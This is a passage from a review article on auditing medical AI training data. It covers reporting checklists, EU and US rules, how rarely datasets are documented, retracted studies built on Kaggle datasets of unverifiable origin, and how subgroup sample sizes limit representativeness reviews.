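|---|---|
| 5a, 5b | Sources of the development and test data, reasons for using them, how representative they are, and the collection dates |
| 6a, 6b, 6c | Type of care, number and location of centres, eligibility rules, and treatments received |
| 7 | Any processing and quality checks, and whether these were similar across social groups |
| 11 | Handling of missing data, and reasons for leaving any data out |
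| 16 | Differences between the development and test data |
| 20a, 20b | Number of patients with and without the outcome, and patient characteristics, treatments, outcome events and missing data for each source |
| 20c | Comparison of important variables between the development and test data |

Some of these items would reveal known confounders. Under item 20b, a study that pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH would have to report the number of pneumonia cases at each, which is enough to show how much the rates differ. The items on treatments would prompt researchers studying pneumothorax to report how many patients already had a chest drain. But a scanner inside one hospital is neither a separate source nor a separate setting, so researchers could follow the checklist closely and never mention that most of the sick patients were imaged on scanner A.

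The checklist also doesn't require anyone to test the data. Item 7 covers "any" quality checking, so authors who did none could say so and still comply. Collins and colleagues state that the checklist is not a tool for judging quality, and refer readers to a separate tool, PROBAST, for assessing a model's risk of bias.

### Representativeness

STANDING Together is an international programme that recommends how to report who is in a health dataset and who is missing. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) describes how the programme reached its recommendations. The team drafted 30 items from a review of existing guidance and a survey, then put them to a Delphi study, in which experts vote and comment in rounds and the organisers revise the wording between votes. The first online round had 194 voters and the second had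 106. A third round, with 71 voters, dealt with a single item from a public consultation. Twenty-six people then met in Birmingham, England, in June 2023, removed three items and added one, which left 29.

The voting rules affect how much this consensus is worth. In the online rounds, the team would drop an item only if at least 75% of voters wanted it out, and no item reached that threshold. At the meeting, an item needed 70% of the votes to stay in, so a group of 26 people made all the cuts. The researchers acknowledge that tired respondents may have accepted most items without much thought. They report that the programme reached 58 countries, but that count includes people who only read the drafts on its website, and the voters came from 25 countries. The process is good evidence that people in the field agree on these practices, but it was not designed to test whether the practices make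 models safer.

Eighteen of the recommendations are for curators, the people who build a dataset. Curators should write a plain-language summary, say where the data came from and how they sampled them, and list the patient groups in the dataset. They should name any groups they know to be missing and explain why. They should also say whether patients reported attributes such as ethnicity themselves, and what proportion of entries are "unknown" or "other". Curators should describe any known differences in how the data were acquired across groups, with details of the devices where possible. The paper's example is the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures blood oxygen through the skin and gives readings that are too high in people with darker skin.

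The other eleven recommendations are for data users, who build or test AI tools with the dataset. Before testing, they should identify the groups that the tool might serve badly. They should justify their choice of data for the tool's intended patients and report how well the tool performs in each group. They should also look for poor performance in groups they had not identified, and plan how to manage any risk they find. The recommendations therefore require a description of the data and a test of the model, but not a test of whether an attribute predicts the label. Because the groups are groups of people, users could follow every recommendation without comparing the two scanners.

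Under one item, curators should publish only totals if detailed attributes might identify or endanger patients. In some countries, for example, a record of a person's sexual orientation could lead to imprisonment. But publishing only totals conflicts with auditing, because an auditor then can't tabulate the diagnosis by group.

The team leaves organisations to decide whether to make the recommendations compulsory. Laws and Cockburn (2025) write in *Data Fit for Health Equity* that the UK and Australian medical device regulators and the UK's Medical Research Council have acknowledged the recommendations, but that they remain best-practice guidance. They add that following the recommendations in full may be expensive and that few tools exist to help. Laws also co-authored the recommendations.

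The METRIC framework is closer to a guide for an audit, because it concerns the content of the data rather than the paperwork. Schwabe and colleagues built it from 120 studies and grouped 15 aspects of data quality into five clusters: the measurement process, timeliness, representativeness, informativeness and consistency. A developer considers each aspect for a specific intended use. Under representativeness, for example, the developer asks whether each relevant part of the dataset has a reasonable balance of labels. The researchers describe a dataset that fails this check because everyone aged 20 to 40 is healthy, although the disease occurs at that age. A developer who treated each scanner as a relevant part would notice the lopsided counts. But the framework doesn't yet include guidance on how to measure any of the 15 aspects, so the developer has to choose which parts to compare and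 what threshold should raise concern.

Chew and Ngiam (2026), in *Important Ethical, Technical, and Epidemiological Considerations in an AI Tool Production (ETEPAI)*, reviewed 30 frameworks and warned that the growing number of similar, lengthy guidelines could lead to confusion and inconsistent use. They proposed a new framework that combines the others.

### What the law requires

Older health data laws mostly protect patients' privacy. Rostamzadeh and colleagues cite a 2019 legal analysis which found that HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, places no limits on the use of data once identifying details have been removed. It also found that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation focuses on notice, consent and deletion. These laws regulate whether a hospital may share its scans, but they don't require it to check whether the scans are fit to train a model.

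The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, deals with training data directly and has strict rules for "high-risk" systems. Rebocho, Marques and colleagues (2026) explain in *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare* that these include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and that needs assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that EU governments authorise to assess products before sale.

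Article 10(3) of the Act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. Article 10(2) requires providers to manage the origin and collection of the data, identify gaps and shortcomings, examine the data for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, and take measures against any biases they find. Annex IV requires a written description that includes the provenance of the data, how the provider selected them, and the labelling and cleaning methods.

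Unlike the voluntary documents, Article 10 therefore requires both a description and a test. Data in which the scanner reveals the diagnosis could lead doctors to miss disease, so it is reasonable to read this as a bias that affects health. But the Act does not specify a method or threshold. A provider could find that its data has balanced proportions of men and women and argue that it had examined the data for bias. Rebocho and colleagues also report that ambiguities in the Act have left developers and regulators uncertain, and that guidance on how to build fairness into a system is still lacking.

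The EU has been revising the Act, so manufacturers should take the starting date and scope of these duties from the current consolidated text, not the 2024 version. The 2024 text applied them to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A month later, it proposed changes to the medical device rules under which Article 10 would no longer apply to devices directly, and the Commission would instead add such requirements to device law.

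The European Health Data Space regulation, which the EU adopted in 2025 to make health records available for research, creates a data quality and utility label for datasets. Holders must provide the label for datasets collected with public funding, and it is optional for others. It covers documentation, technical quality, quality management, population coverage and changes made to the data. Technical quality includes completeness, accuracy and uniqueness, so holders have to measure some properties, such as the number of duplicate records, and not just describe them. The label also covers how far the holder has examined the data for bias. But the holder cannot know every label that future users will add to the data, so the problem with the MIMIC-III Healthsheet applies here too. The rules on research use mostly apply from March 2029.

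The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI-enabled devices before sale, and in January 2025 it issued draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit. The draft recommends that they describe how they collected and labelled their data, how they kept training and test data apart, and how well the data represent the intended patients. It also recommends reporting the model's performance in relevant subgroups. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers even when it is final, although reviewers are likely to question a company that ignores it. In 2021, the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published a shared principle that datasets should represent the intended patient population, as Alderman and colleagues note.

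Since January 2025, a separate US rule has required companies that sell certified electronic health record systems to give hospital staff access to certain facts about any predictive decision-support software they supply as part of those systems. These facts include the criteria for including patients in the training data, how representative those patients were, how relevant the data are to the place of use, and the results of any external validation. The rule does not require companies to test the data. In December 2025, the health department office that wrote the rule proposed withdrawing these disclosure requirements.

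### Who checks, and how often

| Practice or law | What it demands | Who checks, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet, Healthsheet, data card | Description | The organisation that uses the form, if it chooses to |
| TRIPOD+AI | Description | Journal editors and peer reviewers, before publication |
| STANDING Together | Description of the data, test of the model by patient group | Any funder, journal or regulator that adopts it |
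| METRIC | Review of 15 aspects, with no set method | The developer |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Description and test of the data, with no set method | A notified body, before sale |
| European Health Data Space label | Description, with some measurements | The authority that grants access to the data, if it doubts the label |
| FDA draft guidance | Description of the data, test of the model by patient group | FDA reviewers, when the company applies |
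| US rule for health record systems | Description | The body that certifies the software |

Notified bodies have the strongest powers on this list. Under the 2024 text of the AI Act, they can get access to the training and test data when they need it, and must run their own tests if they are not satisfied with the manufacturer's. A notified body could therefore make the table of diagnosis by scanner if the manufacturer had kept the scanner names and the body asked for them.

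It is much less clear how often audits must be repeated. Rebocho and colleagues reviewed 66 documents, 17 of which dealt with audits, and found no formal requirement for the frequency of internal or external audits and no harmonised guidance on who should be on an audit team. Their search leaned towards European sources and included only 11 official documents, so they could have missed a national rule. But their finding on frequency fits the laws above, which mostly require checks at the point of approval.

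Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, notified bodies must audit a manufacturer's quality management system at least once every 12 months, except for the lowest-risk devices. The auditors check whether the company follows its approved procedures. If those procedures require a new data audit each time the company retrains its model, the auditors can check that the company did one. Otherwise, the company can pass the yearly audit without anyone examining the dataset.

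Rebocho and colleagues report a proposal to close this gap by making approvals expire, so that regulators would have to reassess each system. More checks would add to already considerable costs. Certification under the AI Act amounts to 10% to 14% of a system's development costs, according to one estimate in the review. Regulators would also need enough staff to do the checks, and in a survey of the World Health Organization's European region, only 54% of countries reported having an agency responsible for assessing and approving AI systems.

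## Do documentation and provenance checks expose faults in practice?

Most of the practices in the last section are voluntary, and few makers of health datasets follow them. Researchers have hardly tested whether a completed datasheet helps anyone find a fault. The best evidence that checks work comes from a few datasets whose origins people investigated only after other researchers had published studies using them.

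### How many health datasets have documentation?

*Dataset documentation for responsible AI* (Heinke, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares five ways of documenting a dataset: the datasheet, the Healthsheet, the data card, the Dataset Nutrition Label and a method it calls Accountability Documentation. The Dataset Nutrition Label is a short visual summary modelled on food labels. Accountability Documentation is a set of three documents that follow the stages of building a dataset, the way software engineers document a program.

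The team split every question in the five templates into simple statements of the information requested, such as "details about the funding of the dataset", and merged statements with the same meaning. This left 138 distinct pieces of information, 76 of which appear in only one template. The choice of template therefore determines much of what a reader can learn. For example, only the data card includes detailed statistics for each field, and only the Nutrition Label covers who wrote the documentation and how well they knew the data.

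| Method | Pieces of information | Found in no other method | Uses found | Uses for health data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | 47 | 1 | 176 | 11 |
| Dataset Nutrition Label | 43 | 14 | 24 | 4 |
| Accountability Documentation | 49 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Healthsheet | 67 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Data card | 53 | 28 | 55 | 1 |

Heinke and colleagues then split the STANDING Together recommendations for people who build health datasets into 51 pieces in the same way, and counted how many each form covers. The Healthsheet covers 29 and the data card 16. Thirteen are missing from all five forms, including any attempts to reduce bias and any bias that the labelling may have introduced, so a hospital could complete all five and still leave out a quarter of what the recommendations call for. Six people did the splitting and settled disagreements by discussion, so another team would probably arrive at somewhat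 different counts.

The last two columns of the table come from a search of published papers, the code-sharing site GitHub and other sources. The search found documentation for 254 datasets, and only 18 of the uses were for health data. People cite these methods far more often than they use them. Of 1,332 articles that cited the datasheet paper and met the team's criteria, 64 (less than 5%) contained or mentioned an actual datasheet.

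The search missed some documentation because it covered only English-language journal articles available through one university's library, ended in 2024, and could not include documents that companies and hospitals keep private. But documentation would still be rare even if the true count were several times 18.

In November 2025, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) launched ATLAS, a free website for cards that describe AI tools and datasets in medical imaging. By March 2026 it held more than 230 cards in 31 subspecialties, according to RSNA (2026), but that total includes both model and dataset cards.

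The work involved helps explain the low numbers. Heinke and colleagues prepared a Healthsheet for AI-READI, a diabetes dataset funded by the US National Institutes of Health, which took more than 15 people over two months. They know of no career or funding incentives for doing this.

A dataset's description may also leave out the facts an auditor needs most. *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology*, a review of cervical smear datasets, found that nearly all reported the number of images but only 46.4% reported the number of patients. Ten thousand images might come from 5,000 patients or from 50. Without the patient count, a reader can't tell how much independent evidence the dataset contains or whether a developer could have kept the same patient from appearing in both the training and test sets.

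An October 2026 study in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* introduced a checklist, TRAM-AI, and tested whether public imaging datasets are technically ready for use. *New Checklist Finds Public Imaging Datasets Often Unusable* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the study. A steering committee drafted 16 items, and 33 experts rated them in two rounds. Fourteen reached the required 75% agreement that they were both critical and feasible.

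The researchers then tried the checklist on ten public datasets. Nine were in a trusted repository, nine had identifying details removed, and nine recorded which patient each image came from. Only three had standard codes assigning each record to the training or test set, and only one had an automated check for damaged files. Without such codes, two teams may split the same data differently, and a careless split can leak information between the sets. Ten datasets are too few to estimate how common these gaps are among the thousands available. The reported items also concern whether an engineer can use the files, and a dataset with the two-scanner problem could satisfy all of them.

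### Faults that researchers find after release

Documentation written at release can't include what others discover later. Anyone who downloads ChestXray14 gets its makers' description of the labels, but has to look elsewhere for the radiologist's check that found many labels wrong and for the warnings about chest drains.

Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this with *In the Picture*, a living review that they keep updating after publication. Their database links each public imaging dataset to papers that report "research artifacts", their term for newly found biases and shortcuts as well as extra annotations from other researchers. A developer could look up a dataset there before using it. The version they describe has 16 datasets and 24 later findings.

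They also found that good documentation doesn't always reach the people who need it. CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, has a datasheet, but it isn't linked to the dataset, so a developer who downloads the images may never learn of it.

The living review has no quality control yet, so an entry shows only that somebody reported a problem. A missing entry is even weaker evidence, because the dataset may never have been examined. With 16 datasets, the review is a working demonstration of a useful service, but developers can't yet use it to clear datasets.

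### Does a datasheet help people notice faults?

Karen Boyd tested this in an early experiment, published in 2021 as *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*. Boyd gave 23 participants a machine-learning task and a dataset chosen for its ethical problems, and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Eleven of them also received a datasheet. Those 11 opened it, and they raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the other 12.

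That result is encouraging, but it bears only indirectly on medical audits. The problems were ethical, and a person may well notice a privacy problem but miss that one scanner took most of the diseased patients' images. Reading a datasheet may also have led participants to think the researchers wanted to hear about problems.

The experiment is also too small to detect anything but very large effects on any single fault. Suppose 3 of the 12 people without a datasheet would notice a particular fault. At least 8 of the 11 with one would have to notice it for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual standard. If 7 noticed, an improvement from 25% to 64%, the difference could still plausibly be due to chance.

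The evidence from health data is weaker, because it consists of opinions. Heinke and colleagues surveyed 29 people who make or use health datasets and asked each to evaluate a documentation method. Users rated the methods "useful" or "very useful" in 37 of 45 evaluations. The team acknowledges that the respondents probably cared more about documentation than most people in the field. The survey also did not require anyone to find faults in a dataset.

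A direct test would give a few hundred developers a medical dataset with a known confounder, such as the scanner used, provide documentation to only half of them, and count how many in each half identified the fault. One version of the documentation should break down the diagnoses by scanner, and another should only mention the scanners. The first would test whether developers notice a confounder when the documentation shows it, and the second whether mentioning the scanners prompts them to check for one.

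### The Kaggle stroke and diabetes datasets

The strongest case for checking provenance began when Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Australia, was looking for data to build prediction models. On Kaggle, a Google-owned website where anyone can upload data, Gibson found many health datasets with no information about where they came from.

In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) checked two large, popular datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, against nine items on data origins from TRIPOD+AI, the reporting checklist of Collins and colleagues. Both datasets are tables with one row per patient. The team found nothing on when, where, why or how the data were collected. The datasets scored 0 out of 9 (QUT, 2026).

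The team then found 125 published studies that built clinical prediction models on one of the two datasets. There was evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice, a medical device patent cited one model, and 86 review articles cited the models. The studies came from 32 countries, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*, and 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles made practical recommendations. Another 11 models had become computer or phone tools, and two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still online.

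### Signs in the data

The files themselves looked odd, with thousands of duplicated patient observations and very few missing values, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*. Real clinical records have gaps because doctors order tests only for some patients, staff forget to enter results and people decline to answer. *A comprehensive explainable AI approach for enhancing transparency and interpretability*, which used a public stroke dataset of 5,110 patients, reported 201 missing values for body mass index, or 3.9% of patients.

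Duplicates need more care, because two real patients can have identical rows if a table has few columns and rounds its numbers. For example, a table of 100,000 patients contains about 5 billion pairs of patients. If there are a million equally likely combinations of values, about 5,000 of those pairs would match by chance. An auditor should therefore compare the number of duplicates with the number expected from the columns before calling them suspicious. Gibson and colleagues also relied on evidence other than duplicates. They concluded that nobody could verify that either dataset was authentic, so the data might be real, synthetic or a mixture.

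### What the users wrote about the data's origin

The published papers give conflicting origins for the stroke data. According to Retraction Watch, two referred to clinics in Bangladesh, another to clinical volunteers, another to "prestigious healthcare organizations" such as the WHO, and another to electronic health records held by the consulting firm McKinsey & Company. At most one of these accounts can be true, so most of the papers gave a false or unsupported origin. Adrian Barnett, the statistician who supervised the work, said that most of these authors were "clearly lying", but the contradictions don't establish that, since some may have copied a wrong description in good faith.

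Some of the claims fail simple checks that need only the paper itself. *Predictive modelling and identification of key risk factors for stroke* combines two of the accounts, that McKinsey created the dataset and that the data come from the medical records of 5,110 people in Bangladesh. The paper also gives an original size of 29,072 records, of which 30% are public. But 30% of 29,072 is about 8,700, so the figures don't match unless somebody removed about 3,600 more records.

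*A comprehensive explainable AI approach* describes 5,110 hospital inpatients, apparently the same data. It counts 4,869 without a stroke and 249 with one, which adds up to 5,118.

Sahriar, Mauya and colleagues, in *Unlocking stroke prediction*, wrote that the Kaggle stroke data didn't need ethical approval because it is "a well-known secondary dataset". Their data availability statement names a different dataset, on diabetes among the Pima people, but links to the stroke one. Reviewers could have caught any of these errors by checking the arithmetic or following the link. A miscounted total is a small mistake, but it suggests that neither the authors nor the reviewers looked closely at the table.

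Some replies also pointed to a dataset's popularity instead of its provenance. When Gibson and Barnett raised their concerns on PubPeer, a website for commenting on published research, one author responded by citing 25 other articles that had used the same data and arguing that the dataset "remains a commonly accepted resource" in the field. Those articles may have relied on one another in the same way, so their number is not evidence that the patients exist.

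Review articles spread the problem. Barnett called this a "laundering effect", because few readers go back to the original data once a result appears in a review. For example, 10 of the articles in the systematic review *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction* used Kaggle data, while three used electronic health records and two used disease registries. Someone who reads only that review's conclusions would have no reason to suspect that the evidence behind them might not describe real patients.

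### What happened after the check

In April 2026, *Scientific Reports* retracted the paper from the PubPeer exchange because its authors couldn't provide information about the provenance or accuracy of the data. By the time of Retraction Watch's report, the journal had retracted two more papers for the same reason and was investigating another three. According to QUT, journals had retracted seven articles by 10 July, about 6% of the 125. Elsevier and MDPI, which published nine and 11 of the papers, said they were looking into the matter.

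A Kaggle spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the platform relies on its users to report where data came from, that synthetic data are "entirely legitimate" there, and that such datasets are meant for testing methods, not as primary evidence for medical decisions. Kaggle left the two datasets up because they didn't violate its terms of service. A representative told Gibson that the company was working on better ways to highlight synthetic data.

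Kaggle's distinction between testing methods and treating patients is sound, but it protects patients only if users know which kind of data they have. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, for example, uses a public set of 1,000 records as a benchmark for comparing methods and states that the researchers couldn't confirm whether the measurements came from real patients. Readers therefore know not to apply the model to anyone.

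There is less evidence of harm than of bad data. The signs of clinical use that Retraction Watch describes come from statements in the papers. One article said that a hospital in Indonesia would use its model, another claimed that its model had diagnosed a stroke, and a third team said it was deploying its model in a local heart clinic. These statements don't establish how many patients the models affected or whether the models gave bad advice. A provenance check removes the reason to trust a model's predictions, but finding out how wrong they are would require testing the model on real patients.

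### Who found the other cases

Similar cases have come to light since late 2025 through equally simple methods. Gibson and Barnett looked at a Kaggle folder of photographs called "droopy", which was supposed to show 1,024 different stroke patients. A paper in *Scientific Reports* had used the folder to train a model for detecting strokes in real time. The photographs included Sylvester Stallone, George Clooney and Angelina Jolie. Gibson and Barnett also identified children and people with Bell's palsy, a different cause of facial drooping, using a reverse image search, which finds other copies of a picture on the web. The journal has added a warning to the paper.

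Another set of Kaggle photographs was meant for detecting autism from children's faces. Dominy, in *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset*, reports that its developer had collected unverified images from websites related to autism. Nobody had confirmed the diagnoses, so the labels showed little more than which kind of website each picture came from. A reviewer exposed the problem, but by December 2025 an estimated 90 or more published papers had already used the images. Investigations and a double-digit number of retractions followed.

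More than a dozen papers since 2023 have reported predicting blood type from fingerprints. Researchers in Australia found that the images appear to come from a single collection that has no information on blood type, according to Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026). The high accuracy reported in the papers should have worried reviewers. If somebody attached blood types to the prints at random, a model could do no better than chance on new people, so high scores would have to come from something else, such as copies of the same print in the training and test sets.

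Wolsink (2026), in *Our dataset does not contain EEG data*, describes three papers on detecting lies from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The authors tested their models on two datasets, one of which, Wolsink's own, contains no EEG recordings. In this case, a decision to retract came three days after a comment on the published work.

| Dataset | What was wrong | Who exposed it | Papers that used it |
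|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle stroke and diabetes tables | No verifiable origin | A doctoral student and colleagues | 125 |
| "Droopy" photographs | Celebrities, children and Bell's palsy among the "stroke patients" | The same researchers | At least 1 |
| Autism photographs | Unverified pictures from websites | A reviewer | Over 90 |
| Fingerprints with blood types | No blood types in the original collection | Researchers in Australia | Over 12 |
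| Data for EEG lie detection | No EEG recordings | The dataset's owner | 3 |

None of these cases required a trained model, and most of the checks involved reading a web page, looking at the pictures or asking where the data came from. Provenance checks can therefore expose serious faults with little effort. But in every case other researchers had already published on the data, and luck often played a part in the discovery. In August 2026, for example, a small neuroscience journal happened to ask the neuropsychologist Dorothy Bishop to review a paper based on brain scans that Bishop had published four years earlier. Bishop recognised the data from the abstract, according to Retraction Watch's *When open data are misused* (2026). A reviewer who hadn't made the dataset would have been far less likely to notice.

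These cases also can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, because people report the bad datasets they find but rarely the sound ones. Gibson told The Medical Republic that the team is now studying how many prediction models rely on data of unknown provenance.

### Why peer review missed them

Every dataset in the table got past peer reviewers at least once. One explanation is that "each layer assumed the previous one had done the work," as Graham Walker, a founder of the medical calculator company MDCalc, wrote in a LinkedIn post that The Medical Republic quoted.

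Reviewers also tend to judge the methods in a manuscript, and many of these papers probably used standard methods. A researcher can split an invented dataset properly, compare eight algorithms on it and report the AUC correctly. The modelling would look sound because the fault is in the data file, which reviewers rarely open.

Checklists help only if journals enforce them. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, a systematic review, found notably low adherence to the TRIPOD checklists, especially in the methods and results, and significantly lower adherence for machine-learning models than for conventional statistical ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to machine learning, because the reviewers scored those models on TRIPOD+AI, which didn't exist before 2024, and the conventional ones on the older TRIPOD. The low adherence overall is harder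 to excuse, since the original TRIPOD dates from 2015.

Gibson and colleagues recommend that journals and data repositories make provenance reporting mandatory. The Medical Republic reports that *Scientific Reports* and the PLOS journals have introduced policies requiring high data quality, and that PLOS had published at least one of the 125 studies. A provenance statement is easy to require, but it would not have stopped the authors who named McKinsey or Bangladesh as the source of their data. An editor would need evidence, such as a letter from the hospital, an ethics approval number or the name of someone who could answer questions about the data.

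Felix Ritchie of the University of the West of England would go further and create a register of validated datasets, Dominy reports. A third party would certify the data, and journals would refuse papers that used anything else. The Manitoba Centre for Health Policy in Canada already employs full-time staff to validate new data before adding them to its collection. Such checks would probably have kept out four of the five entries in the table. They might not have stopped the EEG papers, because Wolsink's dataset was genuine but researchers used it as something it was not. Certification would also cost a great deal and might exclude useful open collections. Ritchie's colleague Elizabeth Green tells Dominy that she doesn't think locking data away is necessarily the solution. She praises DermAtlas, an open database of skin conditions, as especially helpful with rare diseases.

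### What a complete record can leave out

The table lists gross faults, such as invented labels, missing patients or the wrong kind of data. A dataset with a flawless history can still contain a confounder. A certifier would have been right to approve the chest X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH, since they came from real patients at known hospitals. The confounder appeared only when researchers pooled the two sets.

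The ATLAS card for RadImageNet, a large collection of radiology images, discloses a possible source of bias without identifying it as one. The card, on RSNA's website, states that radiologists chose "key images" during their routine work, whereas the 8,528 normal studies were included with all their images. A CT scan consists of many slices through the body. If the key images were mostly slices that showed the disease, almost all the collection's slices from the very top or bottom of a scan would be normal, and a model might learn to recognise the position of a slice instead of the absence of disease. It would take a test to establish whether this happens in RadImageNet. The effect might also matter less there, because the collection is mainly meant to give models general practice with medical images before they learn a specific task. But a reader would have to know about shortcuts already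 to see any problem in the card's description.

The same card lists the patients' demographic make-up as missing because the article introducing the dataset doesn't specify it. Reporting the gap is useful, but a writer working only from the published paper can't fill it. Someone at the hospitals that provided the scans might find the answer in an afternoon.

The people who prepare a dataset may not know about a confounder, as with the inverted colours in Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays, and so can't document it. Forms that include numbers depend less on what the writer knows. The first version of the Dataset Nutrition Label, from 2018, combined written answers with statistical modules, and a table showing the diagnoses for each X-ray machine could reveal a problem that its author hadn't suspected. Later versions put more weight on readability. Heinke and colleagues recommend tools that automate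 parts of the documentation, mainly to save labour. If those tools also compared each recorded attribute with the diagnostic label, a hospital could learn something about its dataset that none of its staff knew.

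## Do representativeness reviews show which patients a model will fail?

If a dataset records patients' age, sex or race, an auditor can check whether it covers the people a model is meant for. This check, called a representativeness review, is good at showing which patients a model has hardly been tested on. It is less reliable for predicting which patients the model will fail, because models do well on some small groups and poorly on some large ones.

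### How a review works

The reviewer chooses the groups, counts the patients in each, compares the counts with the model's intended population, and tests how well the model performs in each group.

Skin images are a much-studied example. Reviewers usually sort them by the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six skin types based on how skin reacts to sunlight, from type I (the palest) to type VI (the darkest). *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) combined 29 public datasets containing 1,135,082 images. Types V and VI made up 5.8% of the images but 43.8% of the world's dermatology patients. Children made up 3.0% of the images but 31.2% of the patients.

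Counting images by skin type is hard because few are labeled with one. In the datasets that *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* covers, only 2.1% of images had a skin type label. Gröger and colleagues therefore trained software to predict the missing types, and it did so for about 97% of their images. On 150 test cases, five dermatologists agreed with the software more often than with one another. But even a low error rate can distort the count of a rare group. If the software mistook 3% of the light-skinned images for dark-skinned ones, about half of the images it counted as dark-skinned would be errors.

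The comparison depends on choosing the right population. Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that children are scarce partly because many of the archives focus on skin cancer, which children rarely get. In a dataset for an adult melanoma tool, a lack of children isn't a fault. But a reviewer often can't tell who a tool is for. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* reports that 565 of 948 official statements of an AI device's purpose don't mention the patients' age.

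Counting images by skin tone also doesn't reveal which diagnoses they cover. The 5.8% is about 66,000 images of dark skin, which would be plenty for many tasks. However, Gröger and colleagues found that these images cover very few diagnoses, and that this has barely changed over the years, while the range of diagnoses on the lightest skin has kept growing.

### How many cases a test needs

The last step of a review, testing the model in each group, works only if the groups are large enough. Suppose a model's true sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it detects, is 85%. In a test on n diseased patients, the estimate will usually (95% of the time) fall within this distance of the truth:

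1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ n)

The margin is about 16 percentage points either way with 20 diseased patients, 7 with 100 and 3 with 500. Only diseased patients count towards n, so if 10% of a group has the disease, a 3-point margin requires 5,000 patients from that group.

A serious failure in a small group can therefore go undetected. Suppose the model detects 85% of cases in a group with 500 diseased patients but only 70% in a group with 20. A standard test would find a significant difference only about 40% of the time, so a reviewer who reports "no significant difference" has learned almost nothing about whether the model works equally well in both groups.

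*Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (Feeney, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reviewed six public collections of heart ultrasound scans. One of them, TMED-2, has 599 scans labelled for aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, and 27 are from Black patients. Its three standard test sets contain only five, four and four scans from Black patients. On these scans, one published model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each label) of 33%, 83% and 67%. The 95% interval for the average of these three results ran from 0% to 100%, so the model might be excellent or useless for Black patients. For white patients, the interval was 63% to 84%.

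A model's overall score can hide poor performance in smaller groups. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a chest X-ray product whose average sensitivity is 84%, meaning it misses 16 of every 100 diseased patients. Women made up about 47% of the patients, so if all 16 missed cases were women, the model would detect only 31 of 47, or 66%. Asian patients made up about 14% of a typical dataset that reported ethnicity, so the model could miss all of them and still have an overall sensitivity of 84%. The real gaps are probably much smaller, but we can't rule out these worst cases from the overall score alone.

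Walston and colleagues also calculated how many patients are needed to check a tuberculosis tool separately in men and women. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points requires 139 men and 139 women with tuberculosis. If 10% of those tested have the disease, researchers need to test about 2,800 people. By this standard, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they examined may be too small.

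### What is public about authorised devices

Doctors and patients can rarely check these numbers for devices on the market. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers the public summaries of all 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covers 903 devices, of which 505 had a clinical performance study. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for registered trials of every device authorised by December 2025, which found 34. Walston and colleagues reviewed 545 published tests of commercial radiology products.

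| Source | What it counted | Sex | Age | Race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almarie and colleagues | Summaries that describe the patients | 43.5% | Not given | 15.5% |
| Windecker and colleagues | Clinical studies with information on subgroups | 28.7% | 23.2% | Not given |
| Walston and colleagues | Published tests with patient numbers and results for each group | 13% | 7% | 1.5% |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | Registered trials with results by subgroup | 5 of 34 | 4 of 34 | 3 of 34 |

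The percentages fall as the requirement gets stricter. Reporting how many women were in a study is fairly common, but reporting how well the product worked for them is much rarer.

These figures cover only public information, and a manufacturer may have given the FDA more than appears in the summary. Most of these devices also predate the FDA's January 2025 recommendation to report results by subgroup. Reporting has improved somewhat since an earlier review, cited by Almarie and colleagues, which found that race or ethnicity was reported for only 3.6% of devices authorised up to 2023. But Walston and colleagues found no clear evidence that newer published studies are more likely to report results by group.

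Researchers sometimes include a patient group in the training data but don't report how the model performs on that group. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* describes a review that found 22 studies in which at least 10% of patients in the training data had darker skin, but none reported results by skin type.

### Does a missing group predict worse results?

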